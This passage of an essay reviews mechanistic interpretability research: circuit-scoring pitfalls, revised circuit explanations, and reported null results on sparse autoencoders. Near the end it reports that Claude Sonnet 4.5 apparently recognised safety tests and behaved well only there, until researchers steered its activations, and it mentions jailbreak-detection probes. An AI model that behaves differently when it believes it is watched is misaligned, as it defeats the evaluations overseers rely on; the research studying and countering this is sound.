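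The figures for zeros partly reflect a disagreement between two artificial conditions, because the test on new prompts also used activations from other prompts. The 4% to 8% error rate is easier to interpret, and those mistakes were small, averaging about 1 to 4 points. However, the error rate rose to between 13% and 24% among circuits produced by automated discovery methods, which are the ones researchers have to choose between.

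Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts kept in a circuit normally work with signals from the rest of the model. When researchers replace those signals, a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less faithfully. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. This supports their explanation, but 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general because they selected the cases.

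Another scoring choice can make a circuit look much better than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a component once any one of them is in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this rule raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the search had selected. A researcher who follows this rule may publish a small, neat diagram whose high score depends on connections that the diagram leaves out.

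### Keeping only the stable parts

Small changes in the examples used to find a circuit can also alter the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier's circuit for "African crocodile" that included a part that responds to birds. Such a part may reflect the photographs the researcher happened to use more than how the network recognises crocodiles.

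Their remedy is to delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if the search includes it in a large enough share τ of the runs, and leave it out if the evidence is mixed. If each run deletes every example with probability q, their theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that the decision on each settled component would stay the same after up to r changes to the original set of examples, where

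r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

For example, with τ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, r is 5, so the researcher could add, remove or replace any five examples and reach the same decision. However, each run uses only about a tenth of the data.

The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones, with up to 80% fewer edges on language tasks. The more careful procedure therefore also suits authors who want a tidy diagram. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not to the metric or the replacement activations.

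### Opportunity without evidence of use

These experiments show that analysts have a great deal of opportunity to get the explanation they prefer. Suppose a researcher using Mahale's setup would prefer to report that the behaviour comes from a sparse set of parts in the late layers. 28.5% of the circuits led to that claim. If she tried five combinations at random from those that produced a circuit, she would have an 81% chance of seeing it at least once. She would have a 93% chance of seeing the opposite claim, that the behaviour is distributed over the early layers. She could report either result accurately, with working code.

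But these experiments don't show that researchers select the cleanest result. Mahale ran the whole grid by computer, and a researcher who runs the software once with its default settings also gets a single neat circuit without selecting anything. Similarly, an author who applies the field's usual SAE score or faithfulness measure in good faith will overstate the result if that measure is lenient. Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies all used different procedures, but independent teams would make different choices whether or not they had looked at the results first.

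To detect selection, someone would have to rerun the analyses behind a set of published circuits across a grid of settings like Mahale's and see where the results from the authors' own settings fall. If authors tend to keep the settings that gave the neatest answer, the published circuits should cluster at the tidy end of their grids rather than near the typical result. This test would miss behaviours that a team gave up on. A cluster could also arise if the field's default settings happen to give tidy circuits, so the test would work best on papers that departed from the defaults without giving a reason.

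## Circuit explanations that later work revised

Nobody has yet rerun a set of published circuits in this way, but researchers have revised a few famous explanations. Each history shows what the authors first claimed, which weaknesses they reported themselves, and how long a correction took.

### Twenty-six heads for one name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John met at the store, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

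They proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assigned this work to 26 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
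| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other "backup" heads had unexpectedly started copying the name.

On its own, the circuit produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. It also passed the easier completeness tests: when the researchers removed random heads, or a whole group in the table, from both the circuit and the full model, the two still behaved much alike. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers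 could not explain them. The minimality results were better, since every head mattered in at least one condition, though some changed the score by only about 1%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit, about half the size, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was smaller, at 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads, so a team that measured only faithfulness could have published the simpler circuit. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete, although the two circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search. Wang and colleagues presented the larger one.

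They also acknowledged that they had not studied the multilayer perceptrons, although removing all those after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, and that they had skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They wrote in their introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

### What the circuit's authors wrote about choosing an easy task

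In a companion post on LessWrong, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, Wang and colleagues call their own work "streetlight interpretability", a term Sharkey and colleagues later used. They say they chose the task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and therefore easier to interpret. Researchers who pick tasks they expect to succeed at, they write, create "selection pressure for easy-to-interpret behaviors". They think the task is probably unrepresentative and suspect that most behaviours of language models come from large numbers of rough rules spread across many components.

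The paper is less frank about this. It describes the task as linguistically meaningful and as having an interpretable algorithm, and its discussion expresses hope that detailed study of one narrow task will reveal phenomena that occur more widely. Both statements are compatible with the post, but the authors' clearest warning against generalising from their success is in the post, which was not refereed, so someone who read only the paper would miss it.

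In the comments under the post, someone who helped to answer the reviews praises a critical reviewer for spotting an error in the task definition and a problem with averaging the logit difference. The commenter also quotes the ICLR programme chairs, who asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and for changes to overstated claims. Given this feedback, it would be wrong to conclude that the referees wanted a tidier story. The experience improved the commenter's opinion of peer review.

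Some of the paper's candour may therefore be due to its reviewers. The abstract on the ICLR website, probably from an earlier draft, gives 28 heads and says Wang and colleagues thought the task required logical reasoning. The other version gives 26 heads and omits the mention of reasoning. This is only one paper, but it is direct evidence of what reviewers asked for, which is rare in this debate.

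### How the circuit was remembered and retested

Other researchers often repeated the success without the shortfalls. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a page of course material, lists it among studies that explored the entire circuit for a task, although its completeness gap was as large as 87% of the behaviour. By 2026, language models were also describing the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists its "canonical" heads and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These few mentions are not a survey, and short mentions leave little room for caveats.

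One of the first retests came from the team itself, in a comment under the companion post by a researcher who refers to "our claim in the paper". The researcher describes applying causal scrubbing to the circuit. This method replaces activations with ones from other prompts wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right and complete, the model should perform as before. When the multilayer perceptrons operated normally, the average logit difference fell to 50% of the original. When most of their contributions were scrubbed as well, it fell to 22%. Both results varied widely between prompts. This appears to be the LessWrong comment that Lan and colleagues cite.

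Other follow-ups examined more than average performance. The forum post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports testing the model on about nine million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects for one group of the original templates. The model chose the wrong name in a noticeable share of them and did particularly badly with "Lisa". Miller and colleagues followed with work on variation between prompts in 2024, and Mahale with a multiverse analysis of the same task in 2026.

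The original data also showed a gap in the proposed procedure. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names appeared twice. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, which suggests that the model relies on detecting repetition. But a model that discarded every repeated name would have no name left to output, and GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher probability in more than three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand the model's behaviour on these sentences. A later forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, raises the same puzzle, though its author had not yet tested any heads.

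The later work mostly revised estimates of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, and for which sentences. It does not show that the name movers do something other than copy names. Wang and colleagues had already reported the main weakness.

### Two accounts of the same small network

A dispute over group operations, by contrast, was about the algorithm itself. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the same collection. For example, the six ways to rearrange three books on a shelf, including leaving them alone, form a group.

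Suppose a network receives two rearrangements of a row of books, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement with the same effect as b followed by a. If b swaps the books in places 2 and 3, and a swaps the books in places 1 and 2, then the correct output moves the book in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed one algorithm for such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which they released in February 2023. The network stores each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for undoing c and then doing b and a. With 3×3 matrices of zeros and ones, the trace is the number of books that end up back where they began:

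- The right answer scores 3, because every book returns to its place.
- The three rearrangements that swap two books score 1 each.
- Leaving the books alone, or rotating them the other way, scores 0.

Chughtai and colleagues used irreducible representations, which are matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks. For reorderings of three books, the useful matrices are 2×2. Every score is 1 lower than it would be with 3×3 permutation matrices, so the right answer still has the highest score.

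Stander, Yu and colleagues proposed a different algorithm ten months later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). In their account, the network does not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a rearrangement is odd or even. For the three books, it would check nine simple facts, such as whether the book that starts in place 1 ends in place 2. To check this one, it would compare the place where b puts that book with the place a draws from to fill place 2. The fact is true if the two places match, and here both are place 1.

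A neuron can make this comparison by subtracting the value for b from the value for a, where places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. In this case the result is 2 − 2 = 0, so the places match. When the question is whether the same book ends in place 1, the result is 0 − 2 = −2, so they don't. The neurons in these networks output zero for any negative input, so one neuron alone would give the same output for −2 as for a match. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 2, which distinguishes the two cases. The name "coset" refers to a set of rearrangements that agree on one such point, for example all those that move the book in place 1 to place 2.

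The network can then score each candidate by how many books it puts in the right place. The right answer scores 3, each swap scores 1, and the others score 0. The matrix algorithm gives the same scores, so nobody could use the outputs in this example to tell the two algorithms apart.

### What each team had shown

Chughtai and colleagues drew part of their evidence from model outputs. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, two patterns predicted by their theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. They also recovered the predicted matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations, and found that removing the part of the activations that encoded the product of the two inputs ruined performance. They concluded that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn for this task.

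They also reported that, in the largest group of neurons, their theory left 12% of the variation unexplained, while the product itself accounted for only 11%. They guessed that the unexplained part was a by-product of how the network multiplies matrices, and found that removing it did no harm. Stander and colleagues later disputed the multiplication step.

Stander and colleagues used the same set-up to train 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. They found that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest, including the evidence that the networks store and multiply matrices. They then tested a prediction that follows from their account but not from the matrix algorithm. If a neuron has to distinguish zero from everything else, it should work better when it outputs the absolute value of its input, because negative mismatches will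 no longer look like matches. When they made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the network's average error score fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

Stander and colleagues also claimed to have "completely" reverse-engineered the networks. Ten months later, in October 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had missed part of the structure. Wu's team found that the matrices move a small set of points around, and that the network has learned those points. For the three books, the 2×2 matrices rotate and reflect a triangle, rearranging its three corners. A neuron compares where two corners have gone. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had noticed the effect of tracking individual corners.

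Wu and colleagues also tested explanations more strictly, by turning an explanation into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. A vague or wrong explanation gives a useless guarantee, such as "at least 0%". For networks trained on five objects, the program based on their own explanation ran three times as fast as checking every input, but it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks. They could not build a program from the earlier explanations alone that gave a useful guarantee faster than checking every input. They describe their explanation as a step towards unifying the two earlier accounts, which is a more modest claim than either earlier team made.

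The whole sequence took 20 months, even though the networks had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task. This was probably the mistake Nanda recalls in his writing advice. The dispute was friendly, and Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. ICML accepted the original paper in 2023 and the challenge to it in 2024.

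### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

A third revision concerned how researchers used an explanation. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which parts of a language model recall a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three steps:

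1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle" with confidence.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one word and one layer, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

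Across many facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last word of the subject had a large effect, and multilayer perceptrons seemed to account for much of it. Meng and colleagues concluded that these components play an important part in storing facts. They built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a different answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They noted that ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change how the model answers a question about landmarks in Seattle.

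The paper was appealing because its two parts fit together. Tracing seemed to show where the model stores a fact, and editing at that location worked. Other researchers could reasonably infer that tracing shows which layer to edit.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, released in January 2023, eleven months after Meng and colleagues' paper. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked. The two were essentially unrelated, and editing a layer where tracing had found little could often change the fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, tracing results had some relation to success, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better.

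The tracing measurements remain valid despite this finding. Restoring a middle layer does bring back the answer, but the layer can carry information that the model retrieved earlier, and an edit elsewhere can override what the layer contributes. ROME's edits might have worked just as well if tracing had pointed somewhere else, so their success does not confirm the tracing result, although it had seemed to.

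This correction was itself simplified when Stander and colleagues cited it in a list of studies showing that interpretability techniques can give misleading and contradictory results. That conclusion is harsher than the experiment supports, because the misleading step was the inference from tracing to editing.

### A first explanation that failed before publication

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi caught a mistaken explanation before they published it. They had returned to the name-completion task to find out why GPT-2 small sometimes gets it wrong. They ran 300 prompts and used a public SAE to compare the features active on failures with those active on successes.

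One of the 24,576 features was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, and its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys". It responded almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote down the obvious explanation that the word "keys" activates a computer security concept that interferes with choosing the name.

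They then tested it in three ways. First, they removed the feature's contribution from the model's activations. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct prompts to two). Next, they checked whether the SAE added anything, and found that a simple classifier predicted failures as well from the model's raw activations as from the 100 most relevant features. Finally, they repeated the study with five random samples of prompts. The model failed at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature ranked first in only one sample.

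The researchers therefore kept the behavioural finding, withdrew the mechanism and called the paper an "honest negative-result report". They don't claim to have ruled out every mechanism. Several features might act together, or the interference might happen in an earlier layer.

The behavioural finding also needs care, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as a success only if the model's first word was the right name. On this measure, 79.7% of prompts passed. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in the earlier paper came from comparing the logits of the two names. Under the stricter rule, a sensible continuation such as "the keys to the car" counts as a failure. On the "keys" prompts, the model may therefore have expected something other than a name, rather than chosen the wrong person.

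Each test took less than ten minutes on a laptop. Without them, the paper could have reported a large effect, a memorable label and an intuitive mechanism, all with accurate statistics. But the paper also had a robust positive finding to report alongside the failed explanation, so it offers little evidence about the prospects of publishing a search that finds nothing.

### Ordinary self-correction, or the tidy version first?

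One could read these histories as science working normally. Researchers proposed specific explanations, released enough detail for others to test them, and saw them improved within a year or two. Wang and colleagues measured the weakness in their own circuit. The reviewers asked them to be more cautious, and a member of the team later published a test with less favourable results. Even the mistaken matrix algorithm was useful, because Stander and colleagues knew from it exactly what to look for.

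The other reading is that the publication system puts out the tidy version first and leaves readers to discover the complications. Several facts support this. Two successive teams wrongly claimed to have completely explained the same networks. Some of the most informative comments on the name-completion circuit are under a forum post, where few readers of the conference paper will find them. People who cited the circuit tended to include the diagram but omit the failed test. Meng and colleagues' readers had a neat account linking fact storage to editing for almost a year before anyone published a direct, fact-by-fact check of it.

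The order of events doesn't show which of these readings is right. Even without publication bias, a simple explanation will often come first, because researchers start with simple hypotheses and find the exceptions later. The evidence of bias would be stronger if researchers had known about the complications and left them out, but there is little sign of that here. Wang and colleagues published their worst completeness score, and Chughtai and colleagues reported the variation they could not explain, though they mistakenly thought it unimportant.

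The evidence for a bias towards tidy explanations supports the original complaint's third claim, about distorted beliefs, more than its claim that researchers withhold findings. Wang and colleagues' paper and post included the warnings from the start, so publishing more results would not have helped readers who remembered and cited only the headline.

These corrections may also have been unusually quick because the models were small. Researchers could try every input to the disputed group-operation networks, and GPT-2 small runs on a laptop. An error in an explanation of a much larger model would be harder to find, and fewer people would have the access or computing power to look for it.

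This section includes only explanations that were later revised, so it can't show how often circuit explanations need revision. These explanations were also unusually prominent, which gave other researchers a reason to check them. A more obscure explanation may have gone unchallenged because it is correct or because nobody has checked it. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose circuit papers without knowing how they had fared, such as every one accepted by a conference in a given year, and retest them all.

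## Failure rates and null results that were reported

Until someone runs such a retest, the closest thing to a failure rate comes from researchers' reports of their own unsuccessful attempts, and the best-known figure is from Anthropic.

### A quarter of the prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their case studies include how the model plans a rhyme and how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Early in the paper, they say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this share is hard to quantify precisely.

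"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and notes that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. It presents them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The researchers suspect but cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

Reporting this figure is unusually candid, but the figure is hard to use as a rate because Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them. If they had drawn 40 prompts at random and explained 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%. If they had explained 100 out of 400, the range would narrow to 21% to 30%. But these ranges only apply to random samples, and a team exploring a new tool will probably try prompts it finds interesting.

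The people who built the tool also judged what counted as "satisfying". In the Dallas example, they found the intermediate step they were looking for, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". The same graph also has connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so readers might disagree about whether the prompt is fully or only partly explained.

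Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyming word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tool may have had no feature for the planned word. Only the second would be a failure of the method, but the count is the same either way.

They also say that, given these failures, their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation, so finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

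### Why some prompts fail

Many of the failures occur because attribution graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

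Kamath and colleagues partly fixed the problem four months after the original paper. An attention head compares the current position with each earlier position to determine where to attend. They broke this comparison down into pairs of features, one from each position. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features of "Sally" from the comparison, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

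The new method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The old graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, while the new one pointed to heads that attend to features marking a correct answer. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model works out which answer is correct, because error nodes, the graph's uninterpretable correction terms, hid the earlier steps. They present worked examples but no new success rate.

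Error nodes can also make a graph unusable. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

The method fails on other prompts because the explanation depends on an inactive feature. Claude declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and recognising a name switches this default off. To explain why Claude invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph only includes active features.

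Features can also be too specific. Anthropic's researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active for all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but it takes time and probably loses information.

These causes make the successes less representative. The original graphs work best when the important step doesn't depend on which tokens the model attends to, the prompt resembles ordinary text, and the relevant features are active. If the model processes the failed prompts differently, readers can't infer much about them from the quarter that succeeded, even if the researchers describe that quarter accurately.

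### How other writers passed on the caveats

An article on IBM's website, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, covers the rhymes and several other case studies but omits the quarter figure and the warning that the examples were success cases, so readers wouldn't learn from it that the method usually fails. It opens by claiming that researchers are watching Claude's processes "unfold in real time", but says much further down that even short prompts can take hours to trace. It also quotes Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic saying that there is still much the researchers can't see, and notes that the tools work best on simpler tasks.

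*ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically, calls the circuit behind the Dallas question "particularly well-understood". This has some support, because another team found very similar steps in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the paper's summary describes the model recalling the state and then the capital, and omits the direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The paper also tests its software on questions about state capitals. This is a sensible first test because the results can be compared with an earlier analysis, but good results on a prompt already known to suit attribution graphs are little evidence of how well the software works on prompts that don't suit them.

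*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses a case in which Claude chooses a question to ask a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain. It treats a graph of the model's computation as showing that the model reached its answer through a process resembling understanding rather than a superficial one. A footnote adds that the graph only approximates the model.

The two research papers each make a claim about particular prompts, and those claims don't depend on how often the method works on other prompts. The success rate matters more in IBM's article, which describes for general readers what researchers can now see inside a model. These three hand-picked examples can't show how often writers leave out the caveat about the success rate.

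### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In the same month as Anthropic's paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a null result on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests disguised by a "jailbreak", wording designed to get round a model's safeguards.

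Smith and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 that came from different datasets and used unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capitals. The standard method was a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations, and the alternative used only one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected this restriction to help on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

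The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features did much worse and did not fit even the training data well. Detectors with about 20 features did fit it but lost accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

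Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some relevant information. But the team could not say how much of the shortfall this loss explained. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a very good SAE would struggle.

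SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the main comparison. Removing them probably also helped the linear probe, and they acknowledge that it made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

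The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. It stressed that no single negative result should change anyone's mind by much, and that it was also responding to other groups' findings and the shortage of clear successes. It published the work on a forum as a collection of short pieces that it "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". The team made that decision itself, without a rejection from reviewers. If less prominent teams make the same decision and skip the forum post, their null results go unreported.

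### A promising result that better comparisons removed

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets of yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They tested whether a researcher who already had five standard methods would do better by adding SAE probes.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on a validation set, then measured it on separate test data. This guards against a subtle form of cherry-picking. If one standard method and four versions of an SAE probe are all equally good, an SAE probe will score highest four times in five by luck. Choosing the winner by its test score would make that luck look like an advantage.

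With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

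The project looked more positive at first. After a two-week research sprint, Kantamneni and Engels asked in the title of a forum post what SAE probing was good for and answered, "Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a note at the top saying the results were now much more negative. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them until they built stronger comparisons.

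SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat standard methods on 2.2% of datasets, and this rose to 19.6% when the probes could use every token. But the standard methods were still using only the last token. When they could use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. A researcher who stopped at 19.6% would have had a clean positive result and no reason to doubt it. Kantamneni and Engels say they found the results discouraging because they wanted SAEs to win.

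The final paper appeared at ICML in 2025, so a null result on a popular method can pass peer review. It says there were "surprisingly few" earlier findings that SAEs don't help on practical tasks, and names only two. This could reflect publication bias, but the paper also found few convincing successes and describes only three. Negative results may have been rare mainly because few people had run such tests.

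A commenter on the *Takeaways* post argues that even an ideal SAE might do worse than standard probes in this comparison. The researchers used the same layer of the model for every task, and some concepts may not have a simple representation there. Standard probes can also combine hundreds of weak clues, while the SAE probes could use at most 128 features. Another reply concedes that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unexpected features. This limit on the conclusion is fair, because both this study and DeepMind's tested whether SAEs can detect a concept the researcher already has in mind.

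### How an average score can hide failures

Automated explanation scores seem to provide a failure rate for every feature or neuron in a model. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced them for neurons in 2023. As in Heap and colleagues' experiment, a language model writes a description of each neuron, and a model then uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, so a low score means the procedure failed to explain the neuron.

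Because the procedure covers every neuron, it leaves less room for cherry-picking than presenting a few chosen examples does. But researchers often report only the average, and Smith and colleagues point out that this can mislead. Suppose 99,000 of an SAE's 100,000 features are rarely active and easy to describe, scoring 0.9 each, and the other 1,000 are often active and hard to describe, scoring 0.1 each. The average score is 0.89. But if 10 of the rarely active features and 40 of the often active ones are active on a typical word, the average score of those 50 is only 0.26. Someone studying how the model processes that word will find most of the active features hard to interpret.

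Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active. In this invented example, a count of poorly explained features would be as misleading as the plain average, because it would include only 1% of the features.

### Where failed searches appeared

A search that finds no clear mechanism has no winning method to report, unlike the null results on SAEs, which came from comparisons in which a standard probe did well. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search at Google DeepMind. The researchers tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the task down to five layers that could recall the facts with 86% accuracy, but judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer how those layers did it. They did rule out some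 simple hypotheses. In the fourth post of the series, they asked what kind of explanation is possible when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

Daniel Tan mentions a smaller failure in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a personal post about changing his field of research. He looked for circuits that make Gemma-2b, a small Google model, refuse requests and "largely didn't find anything interesting". He reports this in one sentence and adds in a footnote that SAEs trained on the base model (the version before chat training) didn't reveal any interesting refusal features either. He says others have since independently confirmed that such SAEs don't capture the model's refusal behaviour. Tan also blames his slow progress on poor mentorship, poor self-management and lack of motivation, so a reader can't tell how much to conclude about the model from his failed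 search.

| Reported failure or null result | Where it appeared | Outside review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: no full account of how a model recalls athletes' sports | Alignment Forum | No |
| Tan: no interesting refusal circuits in Gemma-2b | Personal forum post | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues: no satisfying insight for about three-quarters of prompts | Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread | No |
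| Smith and colleagues: SAE probes worse than linear probes | Forum post | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues: no overall gain from SAE probes | Forum posts, then ICML | Yes, for the ICML paper |

All five are public, so none was completely concealed. But only one went through peer review, and it is a large comparison with a clear answer. The two failed searches appeared only on forums.

Nobody has compiled a complete list of such reports, and these five come from a small group of researchers. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote *Fact Finding*, DeepMind's report and the ICML paper. Established researchers may find it easier to admit that a project failed, since readers are less likely to blame incompetence. The small overlap in authors also makes the two null results on SAE probes less independent than they look, although the studies used different data.

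### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By the end of 2025, these results had changed how Nanda's team at DeepMind worked. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve SAEs' scores on standard measures. The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could do. They were good at suggesting hypotheses about unexpected behaviour, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

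Nanda's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, apparently because it had realised it was being tested. The researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one saying it was in a test and the other saying it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from its activations during the safety tests. This seemed to stop the model from treating them as tests, so the results became informative again. Nanda says the field's long effort to achieve near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this.

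Nanda's team now looks for a "proxy task", something measurable today that stands in for a problem the team expects to matter later. Researchers can still explore freely, but after about two weeks they look for an objective test of whether they have found anything. If they can't find one, they try another approach or another problem. Nanda says they work this way because it is very easy to fool oneself and most possible projects lead nowhere.

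This approach makes it harder to mistake an attractive story for a useful result. It doesn't make the failures public, and a team that abandons projects quickly will have more of them. But if the team logged the outcome of each two-week check, its failures would be easy to count.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the field

Two months after DeepMind's report, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew a harsher conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They said the field's returns had been "roughly nonexistent" and wanted it to receive fewer resources.

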